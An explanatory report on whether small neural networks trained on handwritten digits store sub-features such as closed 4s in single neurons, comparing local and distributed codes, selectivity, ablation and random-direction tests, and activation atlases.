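# Distributed and local representations: do neural networks store sub-features in single neurons?

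## What would it mean for a neuron to store a sub-feature?

A neural network is a mathematical function that combines many small computing elements, called neurons or units. In a local (or localist) representation, one neuron stands for one thing, so anyone who knows the code can interpret that neuron on its own. In a distributed representation, each thing is a pattern over many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many patterns. Psychologists drew this distinction in the 1980s, when they began to model memory and reading with networks. Handwritten digits are a small test case. People draw a 4 with its top open or closed, and a network that reads digits has to recognize both as a 4. Training might give the closed 4 its own neuron, or it might spread the difference between the two styles over the whole network.

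### Neurons, activations and directions

A digit-reading network takes in an image as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel, and puts out ten scores, one for each digit. Between input and output lie one or more layers of hidden neurons. A layer is a set of neurons that work side by side on the same inputs, and its width is the number of neurons in it. In the simplest design, each neuron in the first hidden layer multiplies every pixel x by a weight w, adds up the results together with a constant b, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. A common choice of function replaces negative sums with zero:

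a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₈₄x₇₈₄ + b)

The result, a, is the neuron's activation for that image. Activations vary from image to image, while the weights stay fixed after training. During training, a procedure compares the network's scores with the right answer and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many thousands of times. A neuron with positive weights on the pixels where a closed 4 has ink, and negative weights on the pixels it leaves blank, would have a high activation for closed 4s. Because the weights are learned rather than chosen by hand, experiments are needed to find out whether a network develops such a neuron.

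A weighted sum of the activations in a layer, v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + … + vₙaₙ, defines a direction. The n activations fix a point in n-dimensional space, and the sum measures how far that point lies along one line through the space. A single neuron is the special case in which only one of the v's differs from zero. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) uses "single direction" for both single neurons and combinations of neurons. Each neuron in the next layer works on a weighted sum, so it can pick up a sub-feature from a combination of fifty neurons as easily as from one. Single neurons differ from other directions only in that the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately.

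### The digits

Most of the small-network evidence comes from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that Burges, Cortes and LeCun assembled from data of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), the usual version has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of 28 by 28 greyscale pixels, hence the 784 inputs in the formula above. The writers were Census Bureau employees and high school students, according to *Cold Case* (2019), a reconstruction of how the set was made. *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (2025) counts 539 writers for the training images and 535 for the test images, with no writer in both. A network is therefore tested on the handwriting of people whose digits were not in its training data.

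*Wider Networks Learn Better Features* (Gilboa and Gur-Ari, 2019) identifies three handwriting habits in networks trained on digits: 4s that close into a triangle, 2s with a closed loop, and 7s with a line across them. Each is a sub-feature, a property finer than the class label. MNIST's labels record only the digit, so training rewards the network for answering "4" to both open and closed 4s and doesn't require it to distinguish them.

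The output layer has a local code by design, with one neuron for each digit. Masquelier and Kheradpisheh (2018), in *Optimal Localist and Distributed Coding of Spatiotemporal Spike Patterns*, point out that the hidden layers can use any code that serves the task. They distinguish local from distributed codes by the number of different stimuli to which a given neuron responds. The number of neurons that respond to a given stimulus does not matter, because a local code may contain several copies of the same neuron.

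### Four ways to code four styles

The table shows four digit styles over six hidden neurons, each either active (1) or silent (0). The patterns are invented.

| Code | Open 4 | Closed 4 | Crossed 7 | Looped 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 100000 | 010000 | 001000 | 000100 |
| Sparse | 100100 | 010010 | 100001 | 011000 |
| Dense distributed | 101010 | 010110 | 100101 | 011001 |
| Coarse | 111000 | 011100 | 001110 | 000111 |

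*Sparse coding* (Foldiak and Endres, 2008) classifies codes by the fraction of neurons active at any one time. In local codes, at the low end, each neuron is active for at most one item. In the table's local row, neuron 2 is active only for closed 4s. In dense codes, at the high end, about half the neurons are active at once. In the table's dense row, each neuron is active for two of the four styles, and each pair of styles shares exactly one neuron. Neuron 2 is active for both closed 4s and looped 2s, so you can't tell from its activation alone which of them is on the page.

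The dense code still represents the closed 4. The activations of neurons 2, 4 and 5 add up to 3 for a closed 4 and to 1 for each of the other styles, so the layer has a direction for closed 4s even though it has no neuron for them. A layer of n neurons can have only n directions that are all perpendicular to one another, but it can have many more that are nearly perpendicular. When a network uses these nearly perpendicular directions to store more features than it has neurons, researchers call it superposition.

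A sparse code is a compromise between local and distributed codes. Each item activates a small set of neurons, and items share some of them. Neuron 5 in the sparse row looks dedicated to the closed 4 only because the table is so small. Six neurons taken two at a time allow fifteen patterns, so in a network that stored more styles, neuron 5 would be active for others too.

In a coarse code, each neuron responds to a broad range of similar inputs, these ranges overlap, and the set of active neurons identifies the input. For the coarse row, we assume that the four styles can be ordered by similarity. Neuron 3 responds to both kinds of 4 and to the crossed 7, so its activity alone doesn't identify the style, but only a closed 4 activates neurons 2, 3 and 4 together.

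Writers use these terms inconsistently. Foldiak and Endres apply "coarse coding" to sparse distributed codes that represent a value accurately, while others reserve it for neurons that respond to many similar things. Plaut and McClelland (2010), in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, propose two separate scales. Sparsity is the fraction of neurons that something activates, and perplexity is the degree to which the things that activate one neuron are unrelated. A code can be very sparse and still have neurons that each respond to unrelated things. Researchers who study artificial networks now call such neurons polysemantic.

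### Three tests

"This neuron stores the closed top of the 4" could mean that the neuron responds selectively to closed 4s, that an observer could tell from this neuron alone whether the top is closed, or that the network can no longer represent the closed top if the neuron is removed. Testing each of these claims requires a different experiment.

The usual measure of selectivity is the class selectivity index, which Morcos and colleagues adapted from neuroscience. They average a neuron's activation over the test images of each class, take the class with the highest average, μ_max, and compare it with the average over all the other classes, μ_rest:

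selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

A neuron with the same average activation for every class scores 0, and a neuron that is active for only one class scores 1. The categories don't have to be digits. For example, an invented neuron might have a mean activation of 3.0 on closed 4s and 0.5 on open 4s and every other digit. If closed 4s are a separate category, its index is (3.0 − 0.5) / (3.0 + 0.5), or 0.71. If the categories are the ten digits and a third of all 4s are closed, its average over 4s is 1.33 and its index falls to 0.45. Scoring by digit therefore makes a neuron that is quite selective for closed 4s look like a mediocre detector of 4s.

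The index is misleading in other ways. If the invented neuron had exactly zero activation on everything except closed 4s, its class index would be 1, the same as for a neuron that responds to every 4. Every neuron in the dense row of the table scores 0.5 over the four styles, although the code is as distributed as six neurons allow, so a middling score does not show that a code is half local. A neuron with some information about many classes scores low, a limitation that Morcos and colleagues acknowledge and *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) restates. Morcos and colleagues also say that they measured selectivity for classes and did not examine finer features.

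Another problem with averages is that a neuron can have a high average and still fail the reading test. In that test, an observer sees one neuron's activation, sets a threshold, and declares every image above it to be a closed 4. The observer does well if most closed 4s lie above the threshold (a high hit rate) and few other images do (few false alarms). If a neuron has a huge activation for one closed 4 in ten and none for the rest, its average can be high, but the observer will still miss nine closed 4s out of ten.

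Real neurons do behave like this. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) compared measures of selectivity on AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. One of its hidden neurons scores 0.92 on the selectivity index for Monarch butterflies, and 59 of the 60 images that activate it most are Monarchs, so by those two measures it is a butterfly neuron. But 72 of the 1,241 Monarch images (5.8 per cent) don't activate it at all, and a threshold that admits only the top 60 images misses 1,182 Monarchs. At the lower threshold that best balances hits against false alarms, more than 99 per cent of the images above the threshold show something else. The rarity of Monarchs partly explains that last figure, but it doesn't explain the misses. Monarchs make up fewer than two in a thousand of the images in the comparison,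 whereas closed 4s are much more common among digits.

Researchers can choose how strict to make the reading test. Gale and colleagues count a neuron as localist for a category only if every image in the category activates it more than any image outside. Of the 2,239 neurons they sampled in one AlexNet layer, 1,487 scored above 0.9 on the selectivity index, but none met the localist standard. Vankov and Bowers (2017), in *Do arbitrary input-output mappings in parallel distributed processing networks require localist coding?*, use a similar worst-case measure for single inputs. They take the smallest gap between a neuron's activation for one input and its activation for any other, and require it to be above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

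The choice of comparison images matters as much as the threshold. A neuron that responds to any closed loop separates closed 4s from open 4s without error when all the images are 4s, but it also responds to 0s, 6s, 8s and 9s when the other digits are included.

For the removal test, researchers ablate the neuron by fixing its activation at zero or another constant, then see what the network loses. The network may start to misread closed 4s while still reading open ones correctly. Or it may keep labelling both correctly but lose the information that distinguishes them. Accuracy alone can't reveal this second loss, because a digit network has no output for "closed", so researchers can check for it only by training a separate classifier on the remaining activations.

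In the local row of the table, removing neuron 2 leaves no neuron active for a closed 4. In the dense row, removing any one of neurons 2, 4 and 5 lowers their sum for a closed 4 from 3 to 2, while no other style gives more than 1. The sub-feature can still be detected, provided that detection does not require a sum of 3.

The three tests can disagree about the same neuron. The butterfly neuron passes the selectivity test but fails the reading test. The reverse could happen with a neuron whose activation is 0 for closed 4s and 2 for everything else. With closed 4s, open 4s and the nine other digits as categories, its selectivity index is about 0.05, yet an observer could read closed 4s from it without error.

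Page (2017), in *Localist models are compatible with information measures*, defends local codes with two more cases. In the first, he supposes a neuron that stands for his great-aunt. It will respond fairly strongly to a picture of his grandmother, who looked like her, and hardly at all to a picture of a very large wrestler. An observer could use it to tell grandmother from wrestler, although it stands for neither. So reading a sub-feature from a neuron does not prove that the neuron's function is to represent it. In the second case, a local code may hold several copies of the same neuron so that losing one does no harm. Each copy then passes the tests of selectivity and reading but fails the removal test. Morcos and colleagues found many highly selective neurons in MNIST networks whose removal had little effect. That result is equally consistent with redundant copies and with neurons that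 never mattered much.

### From 1986 to the grandmother cell

The two terms come from *Distributed Representations*, a 1986 chapter by Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart. It appeared in the book that set out parallel distributed processing (PDP), an approach that models thought with networks of simple units. Hinton and his colleagues wrote that using one unit per entity is "the most straightforward scheme" and is easy to understand and build. But they recommended representing each entity as a pattern over many units, mainly because this uses a given number of units more efficiently.

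Another of their arguments applies to styles of 4. A network with a local code must classify something as new at a definite moment, then find a spare unit with suitable connections to represent it. With a distributed code, small changes to many weights can gradually split one pattern into two closely related variants. A network that began with a single pattern for 4 could therefore come to represent open and closed 4s as variants of that pattern, without a new neuron. They also sketched how related patterns might be arranged, using chimpanzees and gorillas as an example. One group of units has the same pattern for all apes, and a second group has a different pattern for each kind of ape. They didn't specify the size of the second group. If 4s were represented this way and the second group had only one unit, the code for closed 4s would be distributed while the code for closedness would be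 local.

The chapter also describes an early test of removing units. Hinton and colleagues trained a network with 30 letter units, 20 hidden units and 30 units for features of meaning to give the meanings of 20 three-letter words. It reached 99.9 per cent correct. When they removed any one hidden unit, the error rate typically rose a little for several words, but the network did not lose any word completely. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors, and in 83 of those it produced exactly the meaning of a different word. The network had enough hidden units to use one per word, so a shortage of units does not explain its distributed code.

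Distributed codes became the orthodox view among PDP modellers. Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, argued against this view in *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells* (2009). A grandmother cell is a hypothetical neuron that stands for one familiar person or object, such as one's grandmother. Neuroscientists had recorded neurons that responded very selectively to particular faces and objects, and Bowers took these recordings as support for local codes. He later restated his position in a blog post, *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*. On his account, a single neuron codes for a familiar category. It responds most strongly to members of that category and less strongly to similar things, and the brain identifies the category when the neuron's activity passes a threshold. Because Bowers distinguishes what a neuron responds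 to from what it codes for, he does not count a weak response to something else as evidence against a local code.

Plaut and McClelland replied in 2010 that Bowers had never defined "codes for". The most sensible reading they could find was about knowledge, which a network stores in its weights. They illustrated this with an older model of reading that has one unit for each word. The model's knowledge that "time" is a word is stored entirely in the connections of one unit, so removing that unit removes the knowledge. In this report's terms, the removal test would check that kind of claim. Bowers's evidence, however, was that neurons respond selectively, and a neuron can do that while being one of many in a distributed pattern. This seems to be the strongest point in their reply, and it applies equally to artificial networks.

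They also doubted that recordings could show that a neuron responds to only one thing. In one study they cite, one neuron among 850 responded strongly to one face out of 27. It might have responded to a hundred other faces that nobody showed it, or to some feature that happened to be unusual among those 27. Nobody can test a neuron on everything, but artificial networks are easier to test because a researcher can run all 70,000 MNIST images through one in moments, though even these are only a sample of possible digits.

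Plaut and McClelland's last objection concerns what counts as one thing. Tulips come in many kinds, and toast varies with the bread, the toasting and the spread. Anyone proposing a local theory must decide which of these subvarieties get their own neuron. Wherever they stop, the code will be unable to express some finer distinction that matters in some contexts. Plaut and McClelland argue that distributed patterns avoid this problem because similar things have overlapping patterns, and the parts that don't overlap represent the differences. The same problem arises for 4s in a digit network. If closed 4s should have their own neuron, then closed 4s with a long stem might need one too, and so might slanted closed 4s with a long stem.

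Bowers answered that a local theory needs a neuron only for a class of familiar things that the perceiver treats as equivalent. McClelland needs a neuron for one particular tulip on his table only if he can tell it from other tulips. Otherwise a neuron for tulips in general will do, and the look of the individual flower can come from the many other neurons active at earlier stages. This is a fair answer, but it makes the dispute hard to settle with MNIST. The network's task treats open and closed 4s as equivalent, so Bowers's theory gives no reason to expect a closed-4 neuron. Failing to find one would be evidence against the idea that networks give every style its own neuron, but hardly against Bowers's theory. Detecting a closed top may still help the network classify the digit, since a closed 4 looks more like a 9 than an open 4 does.

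Part of the disagreement is about terminology. Plaut and McClelland stress that a code is local or distributed only relative to a chosen set of entities. For example, the reading model has a layer of letter units beneath its word units. That layer is local relative to letters because it has one unit for each letter in each position. It is also distributed relative to words, since each word activates several letter units and each letter unit is activated by many words.

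Roy (2012), in *A theory of the brain*, calls the same letter layer local without qualification. His criterion is that a local unit has "meaning and interpretation" on its own, whatever the other units are doing. A letter unit meets this criterion because it stands for its letter, even though hundreds of words contain that letter. On this basis he holds that local codes are widespread in the brain from the earliest stages of vision onwards, which is a stronger claim than Bowers made.

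Whether the loop neuron counts as local depends on the definition. By Roy's criterion it is local, because an observer can tell from it alone that there is a closed loop. Relative to digit styles it is distributed, because closed 4s, looped 2s and 9s all activate it, and the network needs other neurons to tell them apart. A network could consist entirely of such neurons, each with a plain meaning, and have no neuron for closed 4s. Roy's criterion is harder to apply to a trained network than to the reading model, because the modellers labelled the reading model's letter units and training attaches no labels. A claim that a hidden neuron means "loop" therefore has to rest on what activates it, what an observer can read from it, and what the network gets wrong when it is removed.

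## What do the hidden neurons of a small digit network respond to?

Introductory texts often describe hidden neurons as detectors of parts. Michael Nielsen's online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* does this in its first chapter, *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits*, which describes a network with 784 inputs, 15 hidden neurons and ten outputs. Nielsen supposes, "for the sake of argument", that four of the hidden neurons each detect one piece of a 0. Each of the four has heavy weights on the pixels its piece covers and light weights elsewhere, and when all four are active, they activate the output neuron for 0. Nielsen uses this scheme to explain why ten output neurons work better than four, although four on-off neurons could label sixteen classes. With four outputs, each would represent one bit of the digit's number, and pieces of a shape have no obvious connection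 to a single bit, though they are good evidence that the digit is a 0. He calls the scheme a heuristic and warns that nothing forces a trained network to work this way.

If networks worked this way, the code would be local with respect to strokes, and the neuron for the closing stroke would respond to a closed 4 but not to an open one.

Grant Sanderson, who makes the mathematics series 3Blue1Brown, describes a digit-recognition network in *But what is a Neural Network?* It has 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 16 neurons each, and ten outputs. He chose 16 partly because that many neurons fit on the screen. He hoped that neurons in the first hidden layer would detect short edges and that neurons in the second would detect larger parts, such as loops and long lines. Some neuron in the second layer would then have an activation near 1 for any image with a loop at the top.

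In the follow-up lesson, *Analyzing our neural network*, Sanderson reports that the weights in the trained network's first hidden layer look "almost random", with some loose patterns but none of the expected edges. That layer has 12,560 of the network's 13,002 weights and biases. The network classifies about 96 per cent of new images correctly, and changes to the hidden layers can raise this to about 98 per cent. When Sanderson fed in an image of random noise, the network confidently classified it as a 5.

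Sanderson attributes this to the training. Every training image shows a clean, centred digit, and training never rewards uncertainty. The training procedure also doesn't take into account which pixels are next to each other, so a short edge has no advantage over scattered pixels that separate the digits equally well. He describes the design as technology of the 1980s and 1990s. His result shows that a network can recognise digits well without first-layer neurons that detect distinct parts of digits, though a network with only 16 neurons per layer may not be typical.

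### What a picture of the weights shows

Sanderson bases his judgement on pictures of the weights. A neuron in the first hidden layer has one weight for each pixel, so its 784 weights fit into a 28-by-28 grid. He colours positive weights blue and negative weights red, and makes larger weights brighter. Ink on a blue pixel raises the neuron's sum, and ink on a red pixel lowers it. An edge detector would have a strip of blue with red on both sides. Without the red, a large blob of ink would activate the neuron just as strongly as a thin line.

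The picture works as a template. Among images with the same total ink (measured as the sum of the squared brightnesses), the one that gives the highest sum has ink in proportion to the positive weights and none on the negative ones. But that image may not look like any digit, and the picture doesn't show how the neuron responds to real digits. For example, a neuron could have a weight of 1 on the 20 pixels where the top of a 4 closes, and a weight of 0.2 on 100 pixels scattered elsewhere. Full ink on either group would add 20 to the neuron's sum, but the picture would show a bright bar in a faint haze, and most people would call the neuron a bar detector.

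The picture also doesn't show the bias. The invented neuron stays inactive for a half-inked bar if its bias is −10, but it is active for almost any input if its bias is 0.

Some of the visible pattern may have no function. The outermost pixels of MNIST images are almost always blank, and a weight on a blank pixel is multiplied by zero, so training barely changes it from its random starting value. *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models* (Baek, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training a network that connects the pixels directly to the ten outputs. Standard training left non-zero weights on the edge pixels. The alternative scores each digit by the distance between its weights and the image, which pulls the weights towards a typical example of the digit. Its weight pictures looked like digits, and the two networks were equally accurate. A messy weight picture is therefore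 weak evidence that what the network learned is messy too.

Large weights are also a poor guide to which neurons matter. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025), Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues measured a neuron's contribution as its average effect on accuracy across many combinations of intact and disabled neurons. In MNIST networks with up to about 50 hidden neurons, trained without a penalty on large weights, this contribution had almost no correlation with the average size of the neuron's weights.

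Wider networks can produce clearer pictures than Sanderson's. Testolin, Piccolini and Suweis trained a network with hidden layers of 500, 500 and 2,000 neurons to model the MNIST images without labels (*Deep learning systems as complex networks*, 2018). Many neurons in its first hidden layer had pictures of blobs and small strokes. One responded most to vertical lines near the side of the image, and another to a ring with an empty middle. Other neurons' pictures were a blur. This network differed from Sanderson's in width, training goal and penalty on large weights, so we can't tell from the comparison which difference made the pictures clearer. Training methods such as dropout, which silences random neurons during training, also affect what single neurons detect.

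Neurons in deeper layers have no direct connections to the pixels, so researchers have to draw them indirectly. Testolin and his colleagues blended the pictures of neurons in the layer below, weighting each by its connection to the deeper neuron. They saw edge detectors and digit shapes in these blends. But the method leaves out the nonlinear function between the layers. In a network that replaces negative sums with zero, a first-layer neuron may output zero for a given image, yet its picture still goes into the blend.

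*Neural Ideals and Neural Codes* (Yerrapati, Dixit and Shukla, 2026) uses a different method, which works at any depth. It averages all the training images that activate a neuron, averages all those that leave it inactive, and subtracts one average from the other. The resulting map shows where ink is associated with the neuron being active. Unlike the weight picture, the map is based on real digits. However, averaging can hide sub-features. If a neuron is active for both open and closed 4s, its map shows a 4 with a faint top, and so does the map of a neuron that responds mostly to half-closed 4s.

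### Neurons that rule digits out

Neurons can supply evidence against a digit, not just for it as the parts-of-a-digit scheme assumes. *Sparsity and interpretability*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons and 26,432 weights. To see how the network worked, the experimenters removed most of the weights and retrained the rest. With 539 weights left, it still classified 90.5 per cent of the test images correctly, compared with over 95 per cent for the full network. Some of its first-layer pictures showed clear shapes and others looked like random pixels. In a second version, the experimenters kept the whole first layer and removed weights only from the later ones. This version reached 93.5 per cent, and it had so few later connections that they could trace each neuron's effect on the outputs.

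When shown a 1, both versions of the network ruled out 0 largely because there was ink in the middle of the image, where a 0 is empty. The second version gave 2 the same score for every image. It therefore answered "2" only when the other nine digits all scored lower, and no neuron had to detect anything about 2s.

In a comment on the post, a reader who studied the pictures argued that the network identifies most digits by ruling out the others. The reader labelled several neurons "not-a-0", "not-a-9" and "not-a-4" detectors. Two "not-a-1" neurons respond to ink near the bottom edge, which separates 7s from 1s. The reader traced this to MNIST's centring of each digit on its centre of mass. A 7 has most of its ink near the top, so centring moves it down and brings its foot close to the edge, while a 1 is balanced and stays in the middle. Few people would think of this as a feature of a 7,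 but it works on this data set.

Neurons of this kind could let a network accept both open and closed 4s without any neuron, or any direction, that distinguishes the two styles. Suppose a neuron has positive weights on pixels where neither style has ink, and a negative connection to the output for 4. Its activation is 0 for both kinds of 4, but positive for a digit with ink in those places, which lowers the score for 4. The network needs other evidence to tell a closed 4 from a 9, because both have ink at the top.

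The comment is one person's reading of one heavily thinned network. Yerrapati and colleagues found a similar mixture of positive and negative evidence in a fully connected network with hidden layers of 64 and 16 neurons. They concluded from the weights between the 16 neurons and the ten outputs that the classifier doesn't rely on any single neuron. The table shows the connections they single out for five digits. A plus sign means the neuron supports the digit, a minus sign means it counts against the digit, and a blank means they don't mention the connection.

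| Neuron | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | | | − | + |
| 2 | | + | | + | − |
| 3 | | | + | + | − |
| 4 | − | | | − | |
| 5 | − | − | | − | |
| 6 | + | + | | | |
| 7 | | + | | | |
| 8 | + | | − | | |

Seven of these eight neurons affect more than one digit. Neuron 6 supports both 0 and 1, which have little in common as shapes. This layer's code is clearly distributed relative to digits. The weights don't show whether the code is local relative to something finer, such as a stroke that some 0s share with 1s.

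The sign of a weight can also mislead, because the digit with the highest score wins and so only differences between scores matter. A neuron that lowers the score for 6 by 1 and every other score by 3 favours 6, despite its negative weight. The effect of a connection also depends on how active the neuron is, which the weight doesn't show. Dixit and colleagues avoid both problems by measuring accuracy directly. They too found neurons that improved accuracy on some digits and reduced it on others, at least in networks without a penalty on large weights. In their network of 50 hidden neurons, pairs of similar-looking digits such as 4 and 9 depended most on the same neurons.

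### Single neurons against random directions

Researchers often find out what a neuron responds to by looking at the images that activate it most. If these all share a curved stroke, they may call the neuron a curve detector. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) cast doubt on this practice in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They trained a convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image, on MNIST. They selected the test images that most activated a given hidden neuron, then chose a random direction in the same layer and selected the images that lay farthest along it.

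The rows of images for random directions looked as coherent as the rows for single neurons. The images that most activated one neuron shared a round stroke at the bottom, and those for another shared a straight diagonal stroke. The row for one random direction consisted of 2s with a loop at the lower left, one of the handwriting habits that Gilboa and Gur-Ari identified. Szegedy and colleagues repeated the comparison on AlexNet and got the same result. They concluded that the information lies in the space of activations as a whole and not in the individual neurons.

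That conclusion goes further than the test allows. They judged the rows by eye, with no score for coherence, and looked only at the extreme images, which can be misleading, as the butterfly neuron in AlexNet showed. Nearly any direction should also produce a row of similar images. Similar digits have similar activations, so the test images form clusters. The few images farthest along a given direction will often come from the edge of a single cluster, and images close together there tend to look alike. So the experiment shows that a row of similar images is no evidence that a neuron is special, though neurons may still be special by some other measure.

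Four years later, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, still described the equivalence of neurons and random directions as the default assumption. They tested it with a score in place of the eye. Their test images had labels for 1,197 visual concepts, such as lamps, wheels, textures and colours, and most of the labels marked the exact pixels that the concept covered. For each neuron, they highlighted the parts of the images where its activation was in its top 0.5 per cent. They then compared the highlighted area with the area of each concept:

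overlap score = (area in both) / (area in at least one)

A neuron counted as a detector if its best score was above 0.04. This threshold is lenient. If the highlighted area and the lamps each cover 100 pixels and share 10, the score is 10/190, or about 0.05, so the neuron counts as a lamp detector. Bau and colleagues say that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

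They applied this to a layer of 256 neurons in an AlexNet that classified scenes. They counted how many different concepts had a detector, then rotated the axes and counted again. The rotation replaced the 256 activations with 256 random weighted sums of them, at right angles to one another. The number of concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops. The rotations removed no information, because the next layer could reverse them and produce the same outputs. A longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports a significant drop in both networks it tested. It also reports that, for most concepts, the best single neuron matched the concept better than the best rotated direction did.

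This result is the stronger evidence of the two because it compares whole regions with labelled concepts and doesn't depend on anyone's impression of a row of images. It does not show that each concept has its own neuron, since a neuron can pass with a score of 0.05 and may detect several concepts. The result also comes from large networks trained on photographs. The same test could not have been run on the digit networks of 2013, because they had no pixel-by-pixel labels for strokes and loops.

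### Why the nonlinear function favours neurons

Without a nonlinear function, single neurons would have no special status. The next layer's weights could undo any reversible mixing of a layer's activations, leaving the network's answers unchanged, so training would not favor one set of axes over another.

A nonlinear function that acts on each neuron separately changes this. For example, if two neurons replace negative sums with zero, and two images give them the sums (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), the activations are (0, 1) and (0, 0), so the next layer can distinguish the images. Rotating the sums by 45 degrees before applying the function turns them into (−1.41, 0) and (0, −1.41). Both images then have activations of (0, 0), and the difference can't be recovered with any later weights.

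*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) identifies the reversible linear changes to a layer's neurons that a later layer can always compensate for. When the neurons use the function max(0, x), the only such changes are swapping neurons, multiplying a neuron's sum by a positive number, and combinations of these. The neurons' own axes are therefore built into the network's mathematics, and training can make use of them.

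This implies that rotation, which reduced the number of interpretable neurons in Bau and colleagues' experiment, should not do so where there is no nonlinear function. Godfrey and colleagues tested this on ResNet-50, a widely used photograph classifier. Rotating the axes reduced the number of interpretable neurons in the ordinary network, but made no difference in a version they trained without the nonlinear function at the point of measurement. In ConvNeXt, a newer design that also lacks the function at that point, rotation increased the number. Before rotation, both networks without the function there had far fewer interpretable neurons than the ordinary ResNet-50, which fits the idea that the function makes networks more likely to represent concepts in single neurons.

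Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, tested this more directly on small MNIST autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce an image from a small hidden layer. He applied the nonlinear function along a new set of axes that did not coincide with the neurons. He then rotated a direction through the space of activations and counted the images whose activations lay within about 26 degrees of it. After training, the activations were concentrated around the new axes. He found almost no concentration around the neurons' own axes or random ones, and hardly any around the new axes before training. Activations therefore concentrate around the axes along which the function is applied, and these are normally the neurons' axes only because designers apply the function to individual neurons.

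Bird cautions that concentration along an axis suggests the axis stands for something, but a researcher still has to find out what. He hand-picked some axes that seemed to track a recognisable property, mostly in networks trained on colour photographs, where one appeared to separate woodland scenes from sea and sky. Other axes showed no such pattern. He divided the MNIST images by digit, not by style, so his results don't reveal whether any axis separates open 4s from closed ones.

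*Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025) compares activation functions that have preferred axes with ones that treat all directions alike, and finds that activations form separate clusters only with the first kind. *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (2026) describes individual neurons as an artefact of the chosen function. It makes sense to ask whether a neuron in an ordinary digit network stores the closed top of a 4, because the network's activation functions act on one neuron at a time. The question would make little sense if the function instead scaled all of a layer's activations by a factor that depends only on their combined size, even though the layer would still be nonlinear.

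Even there, training doesn't produce the same set of neurons every time. Godfrey and colleagues trained pairs of small networks on the same photographs from different random starting weights, then connected the early layers of one to the later layers of the other. When the connection could mix the neurons freely, the combined network was nearly as accurate as the originals. When it could only reorder and rescale them, accuracy fell noticeably, though by less than ten percentage points at all but one layer. If the two networks had learned the same neurons in a different order, reordering and rescaling would have worked about as well as free mixing.

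## Where does a digit network keep the different ways of drawing a 4?

Two networks can do the same job with different neurons, so it makes sense to look for handwriting styles in a whole layer at once. Gilboa and Gur-Ari did this with two convolutional networks that they trained on MNIST. The networks differed only in the penultimate layer, the last hidden layer before the ten outputs, which had 20 neurons in one network and 2,048 in the other. Both classified 99.0 per cent of the test images correctly, but the extra neurons seemed to affect handwriting styles, which showed up only in the wide layer.

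### How an activation atlas is made

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, developed the method for a large photograph classifier. They compare neurons to the letters of the alphabet. Knowing the 26 letters tells you little about which words English has, and pictures of single neurons tell you little about which combinations of neurons a network uses. An activation atlas shows combinations that occur when the network processes real images. Gilboa and Gur-Ari made theirs in five steps:

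1. Run all 50,000 training images through the network and record the activations of the penultimate layer for each one.
2. Place the images on a flat map with UMAP, a procedure that tries to put images with similar activations close together.
3. Divide the map into a grid of 15 by 15 cells and average the activations of the images in each cell. Then rescale the averages so that the directions in which activations vary most don't dominate.
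4. Synthesise an image for each average by changing the pixels little by little until the layer's activations match the average as well as possible. Shift, resize and rotate the image slightly along the way, so that the result doesn't depend on exact pixel positions.
5. Put each synthetic image in its cell on the map.

The fourth step needs a measure of how well the activations match. If a stands for the activations that the synthetic image produces, t for the target average, and θ for the angle between them, the procedure tries to maximise

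score = (a · t) × max(0.1, cos θ)⁴

The first factor, a · t, multiplies each activation by the corresponding number in the target and adds the results. The second is larger when the activations point closer to the target's direction, since cos θ is 1 for matching directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. To visualize a single neuron, Gilboa and Gur-Ari ran the same procedure with a target of 1 for that neuron and 0 for all the others.

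### Closed 4s, looped 2s and crossed 7s

Both atlases had a cluster for each digit. In the wide network's atlas, some of these clusters had smaller clusters inside them. The synthetic images showed that one part of the 4 cluster contained closed 4s, and that there were similar sub-clusters for looped 2s and crossed 7s. The narrow network's atlas had no such sub-clusters.

By contrast, the pictures of single neurons were clearer in the narrow network, where they looked about as much like digits as the atlas images did. In the wide network they were not interpretable. Gilboa and Gur-Ari had considered that a few neurons in the wide layer might behave like those in the narrow one, since researchers can often remove most of a network's weights with little loss of accuracy. They saw no sign of such a group, and activations in the wide layer were not sparse. They concluded that the layer's information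 is spread over all its neurons, and that each neuron has a smaller share of it as the layer gets wider. In some other networks, however, neurons become more specific with width.

Another atlas used the pixel brightnesses of the raw images in place of activations. The digits formed clusters, but less distinct ones, and no styles were visible. This suggests that the sub-clusters in the wide layer are a product of the network and not just of the images. But a missing sub-cluster is little proof that a layer lacks the information. People can see the difference between an open and a closed 4, so the pixels must contain it, but the pixel atlas doesn't show it. The narrow layer might also contain the difference even though its atlas doesn't show it.

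A second control used an untrained network with 512 neurons in the penultimate layer. Its map had no clusters and its synthetic images were unrecognisable, so Gilboa and Gur-Ari attribute the interpretable images to training. This control provides only limited evidence about digits. Its layer was a quarter as wide as the trained network's, and the test images were probably colour photographs, since Gilboa and Gur-Ari say images of similar colour lay next to each other.

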